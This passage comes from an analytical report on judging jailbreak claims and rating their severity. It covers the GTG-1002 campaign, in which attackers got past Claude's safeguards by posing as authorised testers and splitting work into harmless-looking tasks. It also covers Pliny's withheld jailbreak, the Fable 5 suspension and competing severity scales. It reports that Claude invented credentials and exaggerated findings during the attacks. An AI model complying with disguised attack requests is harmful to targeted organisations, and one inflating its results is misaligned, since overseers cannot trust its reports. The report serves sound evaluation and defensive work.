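The success rate that Longpre and his co-authors ask for solves this, provided the reporter counts every attempt. With 95% confidence, nine successes in ten attempts would put the true rate between about 56% and nearly 100%, and 90 in 100 would put it between about 82% and 95%. The reporter should choose the number of attempts in advance, so that they can't stop after a lucky run. They should also explain how they chose the requests, because a jailbreak that works on 50 hand-picked requests may fail on 50 others.

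The sixth check is whether someone independent can reproduce the result using their own accounts and judge. Stanford CRFM sorts evaluators by their distance from the developer: first-party evaluators work for the developer, second-party evaluators work under contract to it, and third-party evaluators have no contract with it, though some cases fall in between. A contractor may have better access than an outsider but may also want another contract.

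People often mistake repetition in the press for independent reproduction, but articles about one company's announcement all depend on the same evidence.

The last check is whether the model gave the user anything that other tools don't. A jailbroken answer may contain only what a textbook, a search engine or an unguarded open model would have provided. Such an answer would still show that the safeguard had failed, but it would be weak evidence of danger. Testers can measure the difference by giving the same task to people who have only the other tools.

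### Grading the source and the information separately

Intelligence agencies faced a similar problem long before chatbots. In 1939 the new head of British naval intelligence found it "intolerable" that reports reached him with no clear indication of their value, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Dealing with fake news*. His division began to grade the source with a letter and the information with a number. NATO still uses a version of this method, called the Admiralty system:

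| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

A first-time reporter gets an F for having no record, while an E is for someone whose record is bad, so an F isn't worse than an E. A 6 isn't worse than a 5 either, because a 5 is for information that contradicts what is already known and a 6 is for information that can't be compared with anything known. In the NATO wording reproduced by Valentina Dragos, evaluators should use a 6 only when they can't accurately give another grade.

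The same wording requires evaluators to consider the two grades "independently of each other". This matters for jailbreak reports because outsiders often can't check claims from good sources but can check those posted by unknown people. A company with a good record might announce that its safeguards stopped an attack but publish no data (B3). A new account might post a jailbreak that three laboratories reproduce the same afternoon (F1). A single score would put both reports somewhere in the middle and hide that the second is much better established.

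People find it difficult to grade a source and its information separately. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) review earlier research in which analysts mostly gave matching grades, such as B2 or C3, apparently because they used the source's reputation to judge the information. In another study they review, US army captains interpreted the codes in two different tasks, and in a third of cases their answers were inconsistent or ambiguous. In a later study, analysts' judgements of accuracy were less stable when one grade was high and the other low, as in A5 or E1. For jailbreak reports, one person could grade the evidence without seeing who sent it, and another could grade the source.

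The letter should also depend on the kind of claim. A skilled jailbreaker may be usually reliable about whether an attack works but much less reliable about whether the resulting answer would help a terrorist.

### What each reporter stands to gain

Developers benefit from looking safe, so their admissions of failure usually deserve more weight than their reassurances. But a developer can also benefit from reporting misuse, because a story about dangerous hackers advertises its model's power and can support its political aims. When Logan Graham of Anthropic testified to Congress about one such case in December 2025, he also asked for government testing of models, more sharing of threat information, and continued limits on China's access to advanced chips. The transcript is in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

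Rivals gain when a competitor looks careless or dishonest. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Yann LeCun, then at Meta, alleged that the motive behind alarm about the same case was "regulatory capture". LeCun might still have been right, but Meta also had an interest, because it had released open models that strict rules could limit.

Governments may publicise a failure to justify a policy or keep quiet about one to protect an investigation. They also issue denials that carry little information. After Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. He would presumably have said this even if the accusation were true.

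Bounty hunters earn money for each qualifying finding, so they have reason to overstate its severity or split one jailbreak into several. The developer limits this by reproducing each submission before paying, although confidentiality terms usually prevent outsiders from seeing the result. People who want publicity face no such check, and a dramatic claim can bring them attention even if nobody tests it.

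Attackers lie to frighten their victims, raise the price of stolen data or impress other criminals. In September 2026 someone using the name MrHex claimed to have attacked American chemical, gas and oil facilities. DomainTools, a security company, judged that videos and screen images made some of the claims more credible, but it found no independent evidence of physical damage.

### How much motive should change belief

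The right question about a motive is how often this reporter would make this claim if it were false. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the report if the claim is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. To update a belief, convert the probability into odds and multiply:

odds after the report = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that somebody has already found a universal jailbreak for a certain product. A publicity seeker then claims to have found one. If he would make this claim 90% of the time when it was true and 30% of the time when it was false, his claim multiplies the odds by 3. The odds become 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. An independent tester then reports reproducing the jailbreak. If she would report success 80% of the time with a real jailbreak and 4% of the time with a false one,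 her report multiplies the odds by 20. The odds become 60 to 9, a probability of about 87%.

The table compares this with a more cautious reporter who has nothing to gain:

| | Cautious reporter | Publicity seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Would make the claim if it were true | 60% | 90% |
| Would make the claim if it were false | 5% | 30% |
| Likelihood ratio | 12 | 3 |
| Belief after the claim (10% before) | 57% | 25% |
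| Belief after independent reproduction | 96% | 87% |

The publicity seeker's motive makes his claim much weaker evidence, but the claim still raises the probability from 10% to 25%. If he were equally likely to make the claim whether it was true or false, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the probability should stay at 10%. Dismissing the claim as false because he wants attention would mean lowering the probability below 10%, which makes sense only if he is more likely to make the claim when it is false than when it is true.

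Reproduction also makes the reporter's motive matter less. The probabilities that the two reporters' claims are true differ by 32 percentage points before the independent test and by 9 points after it. If the tester had tried and failed to reproduce the result, the probability for the publicity seeker's claim would have fallen from 25% to about 6%.

These steps are valid only if each new piece of evidence is independent of the others. If the second tester had only looked at the first person's screenshots and found them convincing, the ratio for her report would be close to 1 rather than 20.

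### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a spying operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. The fullest account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

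The attackers got past the safeguards by claiming to be security professionals doing authorised testing and splitting the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Graham told Congress that they also used many accounts and hid where their traffic came from, and that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Anthropic then banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and improved its classifiers.

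The account does well on the first check because the reporter is a named company. Graham also repeated the main claims under oath, and Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection hosts hearing on AI security* includes the oath in its transcript. An oath establishes who made a statement and makes lying riskier, but it can't correct an honest mistake in the investigation behind the statement.

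Anthropic's report does worse on most of the other checks. It names the product and gives the month, but not the Claude model or the date of the classifier changes. It includes no prompts, logs or "indicators of compromise", which are traces such as network addresses that other organisations could use to look for the same attackers. It also omits how many harmful requests Claude refused, so it gives no success rate against the safeguards. The handful of break-ins among the 30 targets measures how well the targets defended themselves.

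Security researchers quickly complained about the lack of detail in Anthropic's report. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Kevin Beaumont pointed to the missing indicators of compromise and called the techniques "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes researcher Daniel Card calling the announcement "a marketing stunt". The news site BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical details and got no answer.

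Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it has information-sharing agreements, but didn't want to release them to the public. This is a reasonable way to warn defenders, but readers without the indicators still can't check the claims.

The private sharing provides some indirect support. Graham said the recipients included other leading AI laboratories. These laboratories compete with Anthropic and would have reason to expose an invented attack, but none appears to have done so. Their silence is weak evidence because the agreements may restrict what they can disclose.

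No victim, government or outside investigator appears to have publicly confirmed the campaign, although many pages repeat Anthropic's account of it. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) cited Anthropic's report when it summarised the campaign in a letter inviting the company to testify. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods, lists more than 20 techniques in its entry, all citing the same reference. The AI Incident Database has attached 34 reports to its entry, including Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). A reader who treated those 34 as independent and gave each a likelihood ratio of 3 would multiply the odds that the campaign happened by about 17 quadrillion.

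Retelling also introduced mistakes. CyberScoop's article opens by saying that the hackers breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had claimed about 30 targets and only a handful of breaches. At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner called the campaign an attack "against our country", while Graham's written statement described the targets as foreign governments and global companies.

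There is better evidence for a similar operation. *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Hunt.io found an unprotected server in June 2026. It held 2,431 files, including victims' source code, attack scripts and operators' notes in Chinese. The researchers concluded that Chinese operators had used Claude Code and a Chinese model, DeepSeek, to automate attacks. The discovery doesn't identify GTG-1002, but it makes Anthropic's basic account more plausible because outsiders found the same kind of misuse without relying on Anthropic's word.

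To support the claim about China, Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups, and targets that would interest China's security ministry. The hackers also worked roughly nine to six, took weekends off and seem to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. Those working hours would fit anyone with an office job in the same time zone, and an impostor could imitate them. The infrastructure overlaps would be stronger evidence, but Anthropic hasn't published them.

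Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model, where they were likely to be noticed. She suggested that they wanted to be seen. Hunt.io's later find weakens her argument somewhat, because the operators it found also used an American model and probably exposed their files by accident.

The figure of 80 to 90% is the hardest claim to evaluate because Anthropic doesn't define the unit of work. In two sequences that its report describes, Claude worked for one to six hours and a person for two to 20 minutes. Measured by time, the human share would have been between 1% and 14%. But that excludes the time people spent building the software that directed Claude, which Klein called the hardest part of the system and "human intensive". Claude also invented credentials and exaggerated what it had found, so people had to check its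 work.

Beaumont's criticism concerns the last of the seven checks. Graham agreed that the campaign used no fundamentally new techniques, and the attackers relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools. Anthropic answers that Claude added speed and scale, letting one operator do the work of about ten people. This could be true even if each step was routine. Testing it would require comparing Claude with older automation on the same tasks, and Anthropic has published no such comparison.

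Each claim needs its own grade because the claims rest on different evidence. A B is reasonable for Anthropic as a source because it has reported failures that embarrassed it, though it also had commercial and political reasons to make this case sound dramatic.

| Claim | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers misused Claude Code against about 30 organisations | B2 | Detailed account from the company that holds the logs, and a similar case found by outsiders |
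| The Chinese state sponsored them | B3 | Plausible evidence, mostly unpublished |
| Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work | B6 | No definition of what was measured |

Even the B2 claim is of limited use for tracking whether safeguards weaken. It shows that a well-funded group could get past Claude's safeguards in September 2025, but not whether doing so was harder in June.

Anthropic has since published at least one attribution that outsiders can check more easily. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) ties a different group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to the Russian state, notes that public reporting by others agrees, and gives one operator's online name.

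### Pliny's withheld jailbreak

In July 2026, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the pseudonym Pliny the Liberator claimed to have a jailbreak for all the leading models and to be withholding it. No developer, government institute or independent tester appears to have confirmed the claim.

A responsible finder would withhold the details of a dangerous jailbreak, but someone who had no jailbreak, or one that worked only occasionally, would have to withhold them too. Withholding them is therefore poor evidence either way, but it prevents outsiders from carrying out most of the checks.

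Pliny's pseudonym isn't a serious problem, because Pliny has posted jailbreaks for many earlier models under the same name. That record deserves perhaps a C for reliability. It supports the claim that Pliny can get forbidden answers from new models, but such public demonstrations seldom include the number of failed attempts.

How plausible the claim is depends on what it means. If it means that Pliny could get at least one forbidden answer from every leading model, it is probably true, since Franco's automated attacks got hundreds from Claude Fable 5 alone, and a rating of C2 would be fair. A much stronger reading is that a single reusable method unlocks most harmful requests on every model. By the end of 2025, Davies and his colleagues had broken every system they tested, so each model plausibly has some universal jailbreak. But a single method that beats several companies' different safeguards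 would be more surprising. The stronger reading should be rated C3, especially since Anthropic was still claiming in June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for its newest model, as Willison (2026) noted.

FAR.AI's test results, published on 29 July in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, seem to be only weak evidence against the stronger reading. Its toolkit found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but it recombined known attacks, so it could easily have missed a secret one. Suppose the search would have found nothing 95% of the time if Pliny's jailbreak didn't exist and 85% of the time if it did. A reader who had given the claim a 25% chance would then lower that to about 23%.

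Pliny could make the claim much easier to check without publishing the method. One option is to publish a hash of the jailbreak text combined with random characters, which would prevent people from testing guesses against the hash. If Pliny later released the text and the characters, anyone could confirm that they matched the hash. This would prove that the text existed when the hash was published, but not that the jailbreak worked then.

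A supervised test would be better evidence, and readers would not have to take Pliny's word for the result. A neutral tester, bound to keep the method secret, could choose 20 fresh harmful requests, run the jailbreak on each model from the tester's own accounts and have experts judge the answers. The tester would publish only the model versions, the date and the number of successes. If 18 of the 20 requests succeeded on a model, the true success rate for requests like these would probably be between 68% and 99%.

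## How is the severity of a jailbreak judged, and what did the Claude Fable 5 dispute change?

The main proposals judge a jailbreak's severity by how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many tasks it works on, and how easily other people could find and use it. Most of them date from the second half of 2026, after the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June because of a jailbreak. The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was and had no common scale for settling the disagreement.

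### Nineteen days offline

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5 |
| By 12 June | The government learns that Amazon researchers have got past Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | The government imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
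| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on Fable 5 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

The order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models completely. This was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict an AI model, according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). (CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington.)

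Much of the public account of how the government learned of the jailbreak comes from unnamed sources. Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) repeats a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met White House officials shortly after the researchers broke the safeguards. The officials, who included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, reportedly decided to restrict the model, with President Trump's approval. Amazon would not confirm that it had tested the model. Its spokesman said only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. Anthropic later confirmed that Amazon's researchers wrote the jailbreak report, but did not confirm who gave it to the government.

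CNAS reports that the administration attributed the jailbreak to a "highly credible trusted partner". It also says that researchers at several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5, and that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic failed to fix the problem and disable access immediately. Anthropic gave a different account on the day of the order. It said that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. without specific details, that officials had so far offered only "verbal evidence", and that it understood the government had received one potential jailbreak.

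The administration had probably contacted Anthropic before the letter. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted.

### What Amazon found

On 12 June, Anthropic described the method as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said this had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On 30 June, it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

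Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has advised the US government on export controls, read the report after Anthropic shared it. She told the Washington Examiner that the researchers had used a series of prompts to find vulnerabilities and produce test scripts, which someone could develop into working demonstrations. They had tried this on publicly known flaws and on code they had planted flaws in. The report discussed no new flaws in real software, and she thought officials had misread it.

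Anthropic checked whether weaker models could do the same work. Many found the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. All eight models that Anthropic lists for the exploit demonstration could reproduce the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

This is good evidence that the particular answers in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the technique, because the researchers had tried it only on known and planted flaws. If the same prompts would also have led Fable 5 to flaws that no other model could find, the jailbreak would have been serious, and testing weaker models on easy flaws would not have revealed this. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its account describes no trial on harder targets.

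The government may have been worried about those harder targets. It has not published its assessment, so outsiders can't tell whether officials overestimated what Amazon had found or were thinking about what the technique might find next.

Anthropic also objected that if the government withdrew every model with a narrow jailbreak, no company could release a model. This is probably true, because expert testers have found ways around nearly every safeguard they have attacked. But Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards. An official who believed this could reasonably worry more about a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards than about the same gap in the safeguards of a weaker model.

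### What each side had at stake

Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud service and has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so it stood to lose money if Fable 5 became unavailable. This makes an invented or exaggerated report less likely. But Amazon also sells to governments and benefits when they see it as a trusted adviser on security.

Anthropic had recently filed to go public, after a May funding round valued it at $965 billion. Bove notes that the risk of the government switching off Anthropic's models could threaten those plans. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to call the jailbreak minor, and later to show that it could work with the government.

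The government has a duty to keep dangerous tools from hostile states, but it had also been in conflict with Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Department of Defense had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Officials also had reason to present the outcome as an improvement, because they had taken an unprecedented step. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

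By the end of June both sides wanted the dispute to end, so their agreement that Fable 5 was now safe enough is weaker evidence than it would have been if they had still been fighting.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's case that the jailbreak was minor depends on which requests Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block. After the model returned, Anthropic published a list with four categories:

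| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | Block, until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
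| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from mistakes |

A skill is "dual use" if both attackers and defenders need it. A company testing its own network does many of the same things as an attacker, so the classifier often can't distinguish between their requests.

Anthropic deals with this uncertainty by also blocking many requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose users send 100,000 security requests a day, 10 of them harmful. With a narrow margin, the classifier might block 90% of the harmful requests and 0.1% of the harmless ones. With a wide margin, it might block 99% and 1%. The wide margin would cut the harmful requests that get through from one a day to one every ten days, but it would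 also refuse about 900 more harmless requests a day.

Anthropic uses the margin to sort jailbreaks into three kinds. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifier should have blocked but that is very unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June as minor.

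The vulnerability finding in Amazon's report fits that group, because other models could do it too. The exploit demonstration fits less well. Anthropic's own list treats writing exploits as high-risk, and the company says it blocks models from generating them automatically. At least one of Amazon's results therefore seems to have come from beyond the margin, although every weaker model in Anthropic's comparison could produce it. (Anthropic's definition of "minor" does leave some room for ambiguous cases.)

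A wide margin also makes counts of jailbreaks harder to interpret. If a company starts refusing ordinary debugging requests, anyone who gets an answer by rewording one has technically bypassed a safeguard. The number of reported jailbreaks could rise because the company had become more cautious. Reports would be easier to compare if they stated which of the four categories the forbidden answer belonged to.

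### The repair

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the specific technique is now blocked in over 99% of cases, though the model may occasionally still give information too vague to help an attacker. It does not give the technique's success rate against the old safeguards, the number of attempts, or the rate for reworded versions. Without the old success rate, readers can't tell how much the new classifier helped. The rate for reworded versions matters because rewording has made blocked jailbreaks work again before.

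When Fable 5 blocks a request, it tells the user, and Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration, so the repair may have changed which model does this work more than what an attacker can get. That is reasonable if the work was always harmless, as Anthropic maintains, but then the 99% figure reflects little reduction in danger.

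Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, uses it had meant to allow, but it gives no figure. Moussouris had predicted a similar problem on 13 June, when she said nobody could block the technique without making models worse at finding bugs and testing patches.

CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agree the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, states that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure. Anthropic's post doesn't claim this and gives no results from CAISI's tests. A comparison of the same attacks on both versions would be the best available evidence of what the repair achieved.

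### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic concluded from the dispute that companies and governments needed a common way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS. The draft that Anthropic published in July scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences.
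- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, once the attacker knows it.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets full marks, and one that takes months of specialist work gets 0.

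Capability gain and ease of weaponization are easy to confuse because both involve skill, the first at hacking and the second at prompting language models. A jailbreak might give an expert hacker excellent results but need an expert prompter to make it work.

The four scores add up to a provisional level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the factor were five, one critical jailbreak would be as serious as 125 low ones, so an average of CJS levels would mean very little.

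Assessors may raise the provisional level but never lower it. They might raise it because the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, because the developer had no quick way to block it, or because it could be combined with another open finding. The ban on lowering the level stops a company from calculating a high score and then explaining it away. But each of the four scores is a matter of judgement, so a company could still get a lower level by scoring an axis too low at the start.

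Because the four scores are added together, a weak jailbreak that anyone can copy from a website may get a similar total to a powerful one that only a few specialists could find. The two may deserve equally fast responses, but for different reasons, and publishing the level without the scores would hide the difference.

### A baseline that moves

A jailbreak's score depends on the date it is assessed, as Anthropic illustrates with an example in which a jailbreak leads a model to find the Log4Shell software flaw. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the capability gain would be above zero and the assessors would score the other three axes. If the technique found only this flaw, it would get 0 for breadth. The assessors could still raise the final level, because a hard-to-find flaw in widely used software is one of the listed reasons for doing so.

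Scanners now detect the flaw, so the capability gain is zero and the scoring stops at CJS-0. This doesn't break the rule against lowering a score, because that rule applies within a single assessment and this is a new one against newer tools.

The moving baseline makes sense for deciding what to fix first. A developer with ten open jailbreaks should start with the ones that give attackers something they can't get elsewhere. But because the baseline moves, a severity score needs a date, and falling scores don't show that safeguards have improved.

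Scoring a jailbreak by how much new ability it gives attackers could make scores fall while the danger rises. Suppose five companies release equally capable models over a year, and attackers find a jailbreak for each. The first jailbreak gives them a new ability and scores high. By the time they break the fifth model, that ability is widely available, so the jailbreak might score zero. Jailbreaks of a model with strong safeguards would therefore score lower because competitors' safeguards were weak. Each score could be correct even though attackers were better equipped at the end of the year than at the start.

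The baseline also determines how the scale would rate the jailbreak that led to its creation. If weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the jailbreak added no capability and would be rated CJS-0, the lowest level. That is the probable rating, and Anthropic helped write the scale after losing its main product for 19 days because of the jailbreak. Anthropic may well be right about the jailbreak, but its involvement is a reason for caution in treating the scale as a neutral verdict on the dispute.

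### Other proposals

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS published its own four axes for judging a jailbreak's severity. One axis, universality, is whether a jailbreak works for one prompt, many prompts in one field, or many fields. Another, unlocks, is how dangerous the resulting content is compared with what people could already get. A third, diffusion, is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. Here CNAS distinguishes between publishing the general technique and publishing the exact prompt.

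Depth, the remaining axis, has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's draft. It separates jailbreaks that work for a single answer from those that last through a conversation and those that hold while a model carries out a long task with software tools. This matters for cyberattacks because they usually take many steps, and a jailbreak that fails at the third step might still produce output that looks alarming.

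*Jailbreak Evaluation*, from Mozilla's 0DIN, instead describes a score that rises with a technique's "blast radius" (the number of models and companies it affects) and with how easily people can adapt the technique to other purposes. Neither factor depends on what other tools can do.

The same fact can therefore push the two scores in opposite directions. If one technique gets the same forbidden answer from ten models, 0DIN's blast radius grows, but the capability gain on Anthropic's scale falls because the answer appears to be widely available. 0DIN's measure is suited to working out how many companies to warn, and Anthropic's to judging how much one jailbreak helps an attacker.

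### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In early November the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic helped to found, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. It covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls it "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft, though the site could not confirm that Anthropic contributed to the framework.

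| | Anthropic's draft (July) | The Forum's version 1.0 (November) |
|---|---|---|
| What it adds | Capability gain | Capability gain |
| How much it works on | Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope |
| How easy it is to use | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment |
| How easy it is to obtain | Discoverability | Ease of discovery |
| Top score for capability gain | 4: expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts | 3: similar to the same model without safeguards |
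| How the scores combine | All four added together | Two for severity and two for likelihood, then added |
| Role of capability gain | A zero ends the scoring | Sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rating |

The last row may be the most useful change. In Anthropic's draft, capability gain overrides the other axes only when it is zero, but in the Forum's version it limits the rating at every level, so a jailbreak that adds little capability shouldn't be rated as severe just because it is widely known.

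The Forum gives a technique full marks for scope if it works without a redesign on at least two unrelated kinds of attack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. Expert testers use stricter tests for a universal jailbreak, some of which require success on every question. The Forum gives a jailbreak zero for ease of discovery if finding it takes privileged access, specialised computing equipment or a great deal of money.

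The baseline still changes as tools improve. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model flood a website with traffic. Attackers can already buy this service or use a model with fewer safeguards, so the capability gain would be zero unless the jailbroken model did the job better. The Forum says a zero means only that developers should handle the jailbreak through their ordinary procedures, and stresses that it could still be harmful.

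The Forum advises against relying on these ratings yet. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum plans to try the framework on different jailbreaks and is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

### Does a jailbroken model keep its abilities?

A jailbreak can get a model to cooperate and still make it worse at the task. The disguising techniques that Cunningham and colleagues tried on Claude Opus 4 had this effect, but AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol apparently did not. The loss seems to depend on the technique. Scrambling the text of a request makes the task harder to understand, but changing only its stated purpose does not. Amazon's method seems closer to changing the purpose, so it probably reduced Fable 5's ability only a little.

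Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak counts as a smaller capability gain when many of the model's answers are wrong and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good ones. Suppose two jailbroken models each report 100 vulnerabilities, but 80 of the first model's are real and only 5 of the second's. If an expert needs an hour to check each report, finding a real vulnerability takes an average of 1.25 hours with the first model and 20 hours with the second. A simple attack success rate would be the same for both jailbreaks because it measures only how often the model complied.

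The Forum's top score requires a comparison with the same model without safeguards, which most outsiders can't make. Fable 5 is a partial exception because selected organisations can use Mythos 5. They could give both models the same hard tasks and measure how much of Mythos 5's ability a jailbroken Fable 5 recovers. This would also answer the question that Anthropic's comparison with weaker models left open.

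### Who should do the scoring?

Resilient Cyber objects that a scale maintained by AI companies will have the same credibility problem as a software company that rates its own flaws. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, though it agrees the jailbreak was minor at most.

The moving baseline strengthens this objection. Whoever scores a jailbreak has to choose which other tools to compare it with and decide whether their output is as good. A developer that wants a low score has an incentive to search hard for a weaker model that can do the same thing. The developer should at least publish the four scores, the tools it used for comparison and the date, so that others can repeat the scoring.

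Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body to manage the scale, ideally OWASP, a software security non-profit. OWASP is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general. That project's founding members include the article's author, as he discloses, and people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, so moving the scale there would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it.

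CNAS would have two government agencies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, judge how severe a jailbreak is. They would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them along with variants, and try them on other companies' models. The response would depend on what they found, and could range from a simple patch to limiting access to users with verified identities to withdrawing the model. These agencies could test Anthropic's claims in a way that most outsiders can't. But the government was a party to the Fable 5 dispute, so it too should publish its reasons where it safely can.

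The danger a jailbreak poses depends on where the model is used, so even a neutral score would not settle it. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in a model that can operate a company's servers than in one that answers customers' questions. The scales borrow from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and has a similar limitation. For years US agencies used CVSS ratings to set repair deadlines. Resilient Cyber cites research that found fixing flaws by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing them at random, partly because the ratings don't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. The US cybersecurity agency has since stopped basing its deadlines on the ratings.

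None of the scales yet includes a threshold for government action. Anthropic has promised to start work immediately on the most severe jailbreaks, but its example is one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. If the Commerce Department received another report like Amazon's, neither it nor the company could tell from any published threshold whether the report would lead to a phone call or an export ban.

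### A weakening safeguard, or a flaw from the start?

The flaw was almost certainly there when Fable 5 launched. The government learned of Amazon's findings within three days of the release, and neither side claimed that Anthropic had loosened the safeguards in that time. Evidence that the safeguards had weakened would have to show that the same prompts failed on 9 June.

The pre-launch testers may have missed the technique, or seen it and thought it unimportant, since Anthropic never intended to block every low-risk request. Anthropic knew that some jailbreaks existed. CNAS notes that the model's documentation reported one that AISI had developed within hours.

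By the time Fable 5 returned, press reports had described Amazon's method in enough detail for other attackers to try it. This would have raised the discoverability score on Anthropic's scale without any change to the model. But no customer could use the model during the suspension, and the new classifier was in place by 1 July. Neither Amazon nor Anthropic has published how long the researchers took to find the method, so the case gives no baseline for the effort needed to jailbreak the model.

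The only known product change strengthened the safeguard, at least against this technique. Testers could check whether the repair lasts by trying Amazon's prompts, and a fixed number of reworded ones, on each later version of the model.

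## Can accumulated reports show whether safeguards are weakening?

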